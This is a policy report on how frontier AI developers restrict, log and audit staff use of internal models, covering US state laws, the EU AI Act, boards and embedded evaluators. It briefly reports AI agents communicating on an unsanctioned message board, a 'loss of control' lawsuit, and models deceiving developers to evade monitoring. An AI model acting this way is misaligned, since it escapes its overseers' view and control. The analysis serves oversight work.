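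Staff relations may also explain some of the silence. A company that announced it reads employees' prompts would have to explain itself to its staff and, in Europe, perhaps to a works council, so it is easier to announce that it monitors agents. But monitoring an agent's prompts usually also captures what the employee typed, so a developer that checks its agents closely already has much of the record it would need to check its staff. Silence about prompt logs is therefore weak evidence that a company keeps none. Because of that silence, employees may not know what the company records about them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same rules apply to the people in charge.

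## Legal duties to control and report internal use

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that affect how a developer's own staff use its models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act already covers the most capable general-purpose models. The California and New York laws mainly require a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Neither requires it to log what its employees ask a model.

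### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects.

Three of the ten requirements bear most directly on staff. The company must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the first mentions insiders, and it covers people who copy or alter the weights, not employees who only send the model requests.

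The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The law doesn't specify what an assessment must cover, so a company that has studied only whether its model might evade oversight can send a summary that doesn't mention employees. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

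Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It includes unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, only if death or bodily injury results. If one of the invented developer's 12 administrators copied the weights to a private disk and nobody was harmed, the company would not have to report it. The definition can include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, even without injury, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it does not include an employee doing the same.

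Only the state attorney general can sue over these duties, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to send a required document, making misleading statements about the framework and failing to follow it. The act doesn't specify how to count violations if, for example, a promised log is missing for a month. It also gives the state no new power to inspect a developer's systems.

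### Plans that promise little

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Delaney and colleagues also point out that SB 53 and RAISE set no minimum standard for a developer's plan. Whether a developer has a legal duty to log staff queries therefore depends on what it chose to write in its plan.

| What the framework says about staff queries | What the company must then do | What would break the law |
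|---|---|---|
| "We log every request to the helpful-only model and keep the text for a year" | Keep those logs for a year | A gap in the log |
| "We may monitor use of internal models" | Nothing definite | Almost nothing |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, as long as the framework covers internal use in some other way |

The last option has a limit, because a framework that ignored internal use entirely would be incomplete. But the statute's only example of an internal-use risk is a model circumventing oversight, so a chapter on misbehaving models would probably be enough.

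The second option is close to the wording of OpenAI's framework, under which grants of access to unreleased models "may be monitored and logged".

Under this arrangement, specific commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. A developer that promised complete logging and then found an employee whose use left no record, as Anthropic did, could face one claim for breaking its framework and another for misleading the public. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but a company that promised nothing would not need the excuse. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to write that it "may" take a measure, not that it will.

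There is a reasonable case for letting companies write their own plans, because the technology changes quickly. A logging rule written for chat windows in 2025 could have worked poorly for agents that start other agents. Publication also lets the public see when a developer weakens its framework, since a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the developer initially decides which changes are material. In 2025, before the law applied, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covered and called the change minor.

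### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and repeats most of California's law, including the ten subjects. The act requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which may give officials slightly more reason to reject a vague plan.

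The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final one. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, it would have required developers to have an independent audit every year, keep their safety documentation for five years and show unredacted copies to state officials. The final version drops the audit and the officials' right to see the copies. Like California's law, it requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published documents, but this requirement doesn't cover usage logs.

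DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, will receive the summaries on internal use. The department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days from the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer can follow another schedule only if the office agrees. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private parties cannot sue under the act.

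New York could become much stricter without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask all developers whether they log staff use and how many people can use a helpful-only model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* also reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks. The centre's reviewers could point out what a framework omits.

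The office is still small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, with more to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A separate unit under the attorney general will lead enforcement. It was still recruiting lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

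Illinois's SB 315 contains similar requirements and adds independent safety compliance audits, according to The Paypers. If the auditors compare a company with its own framework, as the term suggests, they would have nothing to check on staff queries when the framework doesn't mention them. They could still find that a company had failed to keep logs it promised to keep. In California, such a failure would probably become known only if an insider reported it.

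### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and companies that do not sign it must show compliance by other means. Appendix 4.4 of the code, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, commits signatories to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage carried out by the models themselves. This duty is stronger than California's because companies must protect against these threats as well as describe their approach, but it does not specify a log of what staff ask the models.

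Signatories also send reports on their models to the European AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, they describe how they have used each model and expect to use it, including in building, overseeing or evaluating other models. Under Measure 7.3, they describe all the security mitigations in place. A developer with a two-person rule for weights would have to list it, while one without such a rule could leave the subject out, though a regulator comparing several reports might notice.

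These reports may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper read the code as requiring detailed reports when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, the main document would be the company's general safety framework. On that reading, Anthropic would not have to submit a separate report on Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release.

Legal scholars are less sure whether the act itself covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because it mentions systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" and exempts only those built and used solely for scientific research. Delaney and colleagues say the law is less clear-cut than in the American states, but note that the code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory.

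The possible fines are much larger than under US state laws. Article 101 of the act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act scheduled that power to begin in August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, or 100 times New York's highest fine for a single violation.

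| Question | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company restrict staff use? | Only as its own framework says | Only as its own framework says | Signatories must guard against insider threats |
| Must it log staff queries? | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so, unless the office adds a rule | No express duty in the insider-threat and model-report provisions |
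| Who sees the information? | The emergency services office gets summaries | DIGIT gets summaries and may share them with other agencies | The AI Office gets model reports, possibly only for marketed models |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

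On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. An executive order does not override state law the way an act of Congress can.

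In late November 2026, lawyers were still advising developers to prepare for New York's January deadline. But Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) noted that the new majorities elected to Congress had promised federal legislation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exemption could matter for models that a company runs for the military.

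A federal law could be weaker on internal use than the state laws it replaced. Kwon and Casper examined one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would let regulators request code, data and weights, which neither state law does. But its penalties would apply only when a company released a system externally, so a company that kept its best model in-house would face none. If Congress passed a similar bill and displaced the state laws, the quarterly summaries could disappear.

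### What regulators cannot see

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws, one of which is unclear scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so the hypothetical developer could argue that 40 people using a helpful-only model is not extensive use, even though it is probably the company's riskiest use.

A quarterly summary can also become outdated before the next one is due. A product usually changes through releases that outsiders can see, while staff may retrain an internal model or connect new tools to it at any time. A developer that changed its internal model twice a week would make about 26 changes between quarterly summaries. Neither state specifies which changes require an earlier update.

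The last and most serious gap is that regulators know only what the company tells them. Internal models don't get the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that public chatbots do. New York's register will list the developers but not the systems they run internally. Kwon and Casper contrast this reliance on company disclosure with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

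### A proposed standard for reports

The April 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues would narrow the second gap and part of the third. It sets out what an internal-use risk report should contain to satisfy California, New York and the EU together. For insider threats, the company would give regulators:

- approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, with a separate count for versions with reduced safety filters;
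- how it monitors access, whether it logs all interactions, and whether it searches the logs for unusual patterns;
- which sensitive operations need authorization from several people;
- the results of security tests that simulate an insider, including one working with a foreign state.

If the number of people with access to the hypothetical developer's helpful-only version rose from 40 to 300 between reports, an official could ask why. The official would also learn whether a log exists, which neither state's law now requires a company to reveal.

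Under the proposal, a developer that leaves out a listed item should also explain why the item would be uninformative, because otherwise nobody can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A developer could still keep no log, but it would have to tell the regulator that it keeps none.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a company send an update within 14 days whenever an internal system poses more risk than any it has released and its earlier argument for safety no longer holds. The company would also report quarterly, in case these updates missed something. Minor changes, such as an edit to a system prompt, would not count unless their combined effect was significant. This exclusion limits paperwork, but it is a weakness, because the Grok incidents of 2025 showed how much one line in a prompt can change a model's behavior.

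The standard is voluntary and goes beyond the law in several places. It has no questions about how many people can switch logging off or whether executives are logged like everyone else. A developer that didn't claim to log all interactions could answer every question truthfully while exempting its chief executive from logging. Delaney and colleagues concede that reports are of little use if regulators lack the capacity to assess them.

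### Confidential or public reports

Delaney and colleagues would keep the details of insider safeguards in a confidential annex to avoid helping a malicious employee, but much of the material on misbehaving AI could appear in a public summary. Companies rarely publish penetration test results for a similar reason. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might also read a published report. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since weaknesses they disclose to a regulator would stay out of the news.

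The argument for publication is that few people would read a confidential report, so if an understaffed office misses a problem, nobody else can notice it. Employees are especially well placed to spot a false claim. If a company says it logs every request to the helpful-only model, an engineer who knows of a route that bypasses the log can report the false claim, but not if it appears only in an annex sent to Sacramento.

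Governments can publish numbers while keeping methods confidential. The US government publishes yearly counts of the FBI's searches about Americans, although the surveillance programme behind them is secret. State offices could similarly publish industry totals for access to helpful-only models, or the share of developers that log all staff use, without describing any developer's safeguards. Because there are so few large developers, some totals might need to be published as ranges to avoid identifying a company.

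California's annual public report, which begins in 2027, must cover critical safety incidents but need not include information from the summaries of internal use. New York's report, which begins in 2028, could include that information because it may cover anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

### A law that requires the record

American brokerage firms have long had the kind of duty that the AI laws lack. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker must keep its business communications for at least three years and produce them promptly when the SEC asks. Until a 2022 amendment, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They can now use either that format or a system with an audit trail that lets them recreate an original record after someone alters or deletes it.

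Under this rule, failing to keep a message is a violation even if the message concealed no fraud. The SEC began enforcing it on a large scale in December 2021, when it announced that JPMorgan's brokerage arm would pay $125 million. The firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 it had preserved none of the messages about business that employees sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email. These employees included managing directors and supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy. When SEC investigators requested records in other cases, the firm had often not searched personal devices. In September 2022 the SEC announced more than $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 firms for similar failures.

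The brokers' experience suggests that a legal duty to keep records is not enough unless someone checks for gaps. For almost three years, staff at JPMorgan openly ignored a rule that everyone in the business knew. The SEC had a staff of examiners and the power to demand records, which the state AI offices lack. The SEC's fines were also far larger. JPMorgan's was 125 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

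A logging rule for restricted models could be easier to enforce than the brokers' rule. A trader can move a conversation to a private phone, but the helpful-only version normally runs only on the company's own machines. To use it off the record, an employee would have to bypass the model service, and the cluster's records might reveal that. The rule would not stop staff from taking ordinary questions to an outside chatbot, though those questions are less dangerous.

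Such a rule could also be narrow. The brokers' rule covers business messages but not private ones, and an AI rule could cover only models with reduced safeguards. A duty in EU law would give a developer a firmer legal basis under the GDPR than "legitimate interests", though a duty in Californian law would not.

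## How boards and outside auditors can check compliance

No US regulator has routine access to a frontier developer's usage logs, as the SEC does to brokers' messages. Checking whether staff and executives follow the rules is therefore mostly up to the company's directors and the auditors and evaluators it lets in.

### What each checker can see and demand

| Checker | What it can see | What it can force | Main weakness |
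|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | What it asks for and management supplies | At OpenAI, safety measures and a halt to a model's release | Part-time members who depend on management for information |
| Internal oversight board (a proposal) | Permissions and monitoring results | Whatever company policy allows, such as ending someone's access | The chief executive may choose its members |
| Contracted auditor | Records and systems named in the contract | Nothing, but it can refuse to give a clean opinion | The company sets the scope and pays |
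| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Nothing, but it can usually publish | The company can limit access and redact findings |
| State regulator | Summaries and incident reports | Fines, through the courts | Sees mainly what the company sends |

Stix and colleagues propose that each developer create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. Together they would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety and usage policies through technical monitoring and human review. The board would have easier access to the records than any outsider and could act the same day if it found an executive using a model without an access grant. But a chief executive who appoints the board's members can probably also replace them, so the company's directors should choose at least some of the members.

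Regulators can see more once something has gone wrong, but their lawsuits and investigations don't replace regular checks. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit lets the state demand relevant internal records, which could include usage logs. The Federal Trade Commission, which can also demand documents, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

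### Whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers can open the logs

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of the company's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. So the committee can get information about models that are close to release. It is unclear whether it can also demand the log of what an executive asked an internal model, because OpenAI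 has not published the document that defines the committee's authority.

A right to see the logs would be of little use without people to search them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed that by late October 2026 a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one when the group wrote in September. The group relies on public information, so the committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed.

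The Hugging Face attack shows why directors need more than a right to request records, since they are unlikely to request records of an event they have never heard of. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board since May 12, and one team noticed that month. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose its directors. The trustees and the board receive the unredacted safety roadmap, which describes plans but doesn't record what anyone did. Anthropic's published goal for its planned central records doesn't give the trustees or the board a right to search them.

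Directors could receive a monthly report showing how many staff are not logged, how often staff used emergency access and which executives held grants for restricted models. The reviewers should send it straight to the directors, who should be able to have an outside auditor check it. Directors don't need to read prompts, and doing so would create a new privacy problem.

### Auditing access to the helpful-only model

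Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims made by the developer. Apollo had in mind models that secretly work against their developers, but the method also suits staff access. The invented developer might claim that from July to December nobody used the helpful-only version without a current grant approved by someone outside their team.

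The auditor first defines the population, which is the full set of actions the claim covers. Over six months that is about 1,200 grants and up to 2.4 million requests. The population has to include actions by contractors, executives and agents, as well as those taken through emergency logins and every route to the model, because nobody will check what the definition leaves out. The auditor should inspect the systems as well as the company's inventory, since the company may not know about every route.

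The next step is to test the control. With the company's agreement, a tester requests access to the model with no grant, then with an expired grant, then with a grant approved by the tester's own manager. The system should refuse all three requests and log each refusal.

A program can compare all 2.4 million requests with the access grants, without sampling. People have to judge whether a request fits its stated purpose and whether the approver knew enough to decide, and they can read only a sample. The auditor should draw that sample at random so that the company cannot influence which requests are reviewed.

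If 1% of log entries are faulty, an auditor needs a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty entry. The chance that all 299 are sound is 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%. If only 0.1% are faulty, the auditor needs 2,995. At ten minutes an entry, the smaller sample takes about 50 hours to check and the larger one about 500.

If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen entries from a log of 2.4 million requests and finds them all sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the requests were faulty. But 1% of 2.4 million is 24,000 requests. If an employee sent 50 improper requests, the chance that any of them would appear in the sample is less than 1%, and a sample of about 3,000 entries would raise it only to about 6%. The auditor should therefore also read every entry from executives, administrators and emergency logins, which should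 be few enough to read in full.

For each sampled request, the auditor finds the grant, the approval and the approver. The approval must come before the request and match what the requester did. Personnel records from that month show whether the approver worked for the requester. The auditor can also ask approvers privately what a request was for, although many will have forgotten after a few months.

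An auditor who finds a single fault should learn its cause before deciding what it means. One fault in 299 entries is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.6%. If the cause was an expired rule that affected a whole team, the auditor should check that team's other requests as well as drawing more at random.

### Finding actions that nobody logged

A larger sample of log entries will not reveal actions that were never logged. If an administrator had paused logging for the chief executive, all the remaining entries could still comply with the rules. The auditor also has to start with other evidence that an action took place and look for its entry in the log.

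For computing jobs, that evidence can come from the scheduler and the machines. Suppose the logged jobs add up to 10 million accelerator-hours in a month, but the machines' counters show 10.3 million. The unlogged 300,000 hours could run 2,000 accelerators for about six days. Repairs, tests and system software may account for most of the gap, but the developer has to show that they do. The auditor should decide beforehand how large an unexplained gap is acceptable, because even 1% would be 100,000 hours, twice the developer's limit for running a job without approval.

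Auditors can check cloud providers' bills for rented machines that do not appear in the approval records. Power readings are less precise, but they would be harder for staff to alter if a utility or a separate data-centre owner keeps them. If a busy accelerator and its cooling draw one kilowatt more than an idle one, an unlogged run on 2,000 accelerators adds two megawatts. An auditor who could predict the site's power use to within half a megawatt would notice that run, but would miss one on 100 accelerators.

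None of these records would reveal an executive's private conversation with the helpful-only version, because a few hundred requests use very little computing power. To find it, the auditor needs the model service's own count of requests. Test requests sent at random times would also show whether the recorder was running.

### A control that exists and a control that works

Many technology companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses their controls on security and related matters. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

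For a two-person rule, a Type I auditor might read the policy, inspect the settings and watch the system refuse a request with only one approval. If someone had switched the rule off for a week in September and then restored it, a Type I auditor checking in December would see nothing wrong. A Type II auditor, who samples requests from the whole six months, would probably notice. That week would account for nearly 4% of the requests, so a random sample of 299 would almost certainly include some from it.

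A developer should therefore want a Type II audit of its access rules, but the systems the audit covers matter as much as how long it runs. An audit covering only the systems that management listed could have missed that Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, even if it had run for all 11 months of the lapse.

### The evaluators promised in September 2026

Testing a finished model just before release reveals little about how staff used it beforehand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether monitors cover all internal uses of a model. Checking that coverage requires someone inside the company.

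On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), so a company could hire an evaluator to test its models and never have anyone audit its staff's access.

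On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people and cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations.

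| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication | Does it check staff use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | No approval needed, but narrow redactions allowed | Not stated |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval | No |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Early stage, for testing models | Limited | Not stated |
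| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with approved staff | Two reports, after redactions | Only what models did in internal use |
| METR at OpenAI | Records of the largest reinforcement learning run | After redactions | No, but a second assessment would test OpenAI's monitors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts for six weeks | Released models only, after redactions | No |
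| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Lessons as the work progresses | No |

By December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in or signed terms with them, but none of the published assignments was to audit who used which model and with whose approval. METR, at Anthropic, is best placed to do such an audit. OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitments under the accord but not Altman's pledge.

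Transluce's six weeks of work start in early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work announced in mid-November. Both projects will run into 2027, so their results will take time.

The most informative outside findings so far come from a METR project that began before the pledges. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators with good access to a company can evidently still disagree with it in public.

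Readers had to take much of METR's other work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

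That argument is much weaker for an audit of access. A finding that three of 299 requests had no valid approval reveals nothing about how to train a model. A developer might reasonably ask for a delay while it fixes the fault, but it would have little reason to hide the number afterwards.

There are also few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they considered the agents'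 judgement much worse than a person's. But Krell's objection applies better to judging a whole company than to checking one rule. In the example, reading 299 requests takes 50 hours, so a team of six could audit several controls a year if that were its job.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture does not fit this standard well. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Goodfire's independence is also doubtful, since it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement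 to contract work.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure on the auditor, but a nonprofit then has to find other funding, and donors may not want to pay for routine checks of access logs every year.

Companies pay their own financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. American law reduces this conflict at listed companies by requiring a committee of independent directors to hire and pay the auditor, and by barring the auditor from selling the company many other services. An AI developer could likewise have a board committee hire and pay the auditor of its access controls. This would work less well at a developer like OpenAI, where nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, but it would still be better than letting the audited managers choose the auditor.

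Control over evidence may matter more than payment. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors at OpenAI cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

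Rules that let staff speak to auditors only with the company's knowledge would seriously weaken an audit of executives, because the administrator who was ordered to pause logging may be the only witness. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an auditor cannot expect candour from staff who fear being fired for talking. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help.

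Under its terms, Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. The same arrangement would suit an auditor of staff access, because the most awkward findings might concern the executives who approve redactions.

### The risk of letting outsiders in

Every auditor with access to a developer's systems is another insider, and the Mythos Preview leak reportedly involved a contractor. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before they start. Mother Jones cites OpenAI's approval of team members as one sign that the assessments are not independent. Security screening is reasonable because a spy could pose as an evaluator,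 but the company should have to explain each rejection, and the evaluator should be free to publish how many people the company rejected. Letting the company choose whom evaluators may interview has no comparable security justification.

Auditing access is less risky than evaluating a model because the auditor needs permission records, log metadata, scheduler data and bills, but usually not the weights, the training code or the text of most prompts. The developer can unseal the text of the few hundred sampled requests one conversation at a time, on its own machines. The auditor's account should be read-only, appear in the log like everyone else's and expire when the audit ends. An auditor who needs to see an executive's confidential requests could read them on the developer's premises, with a director present and no manager in the room.
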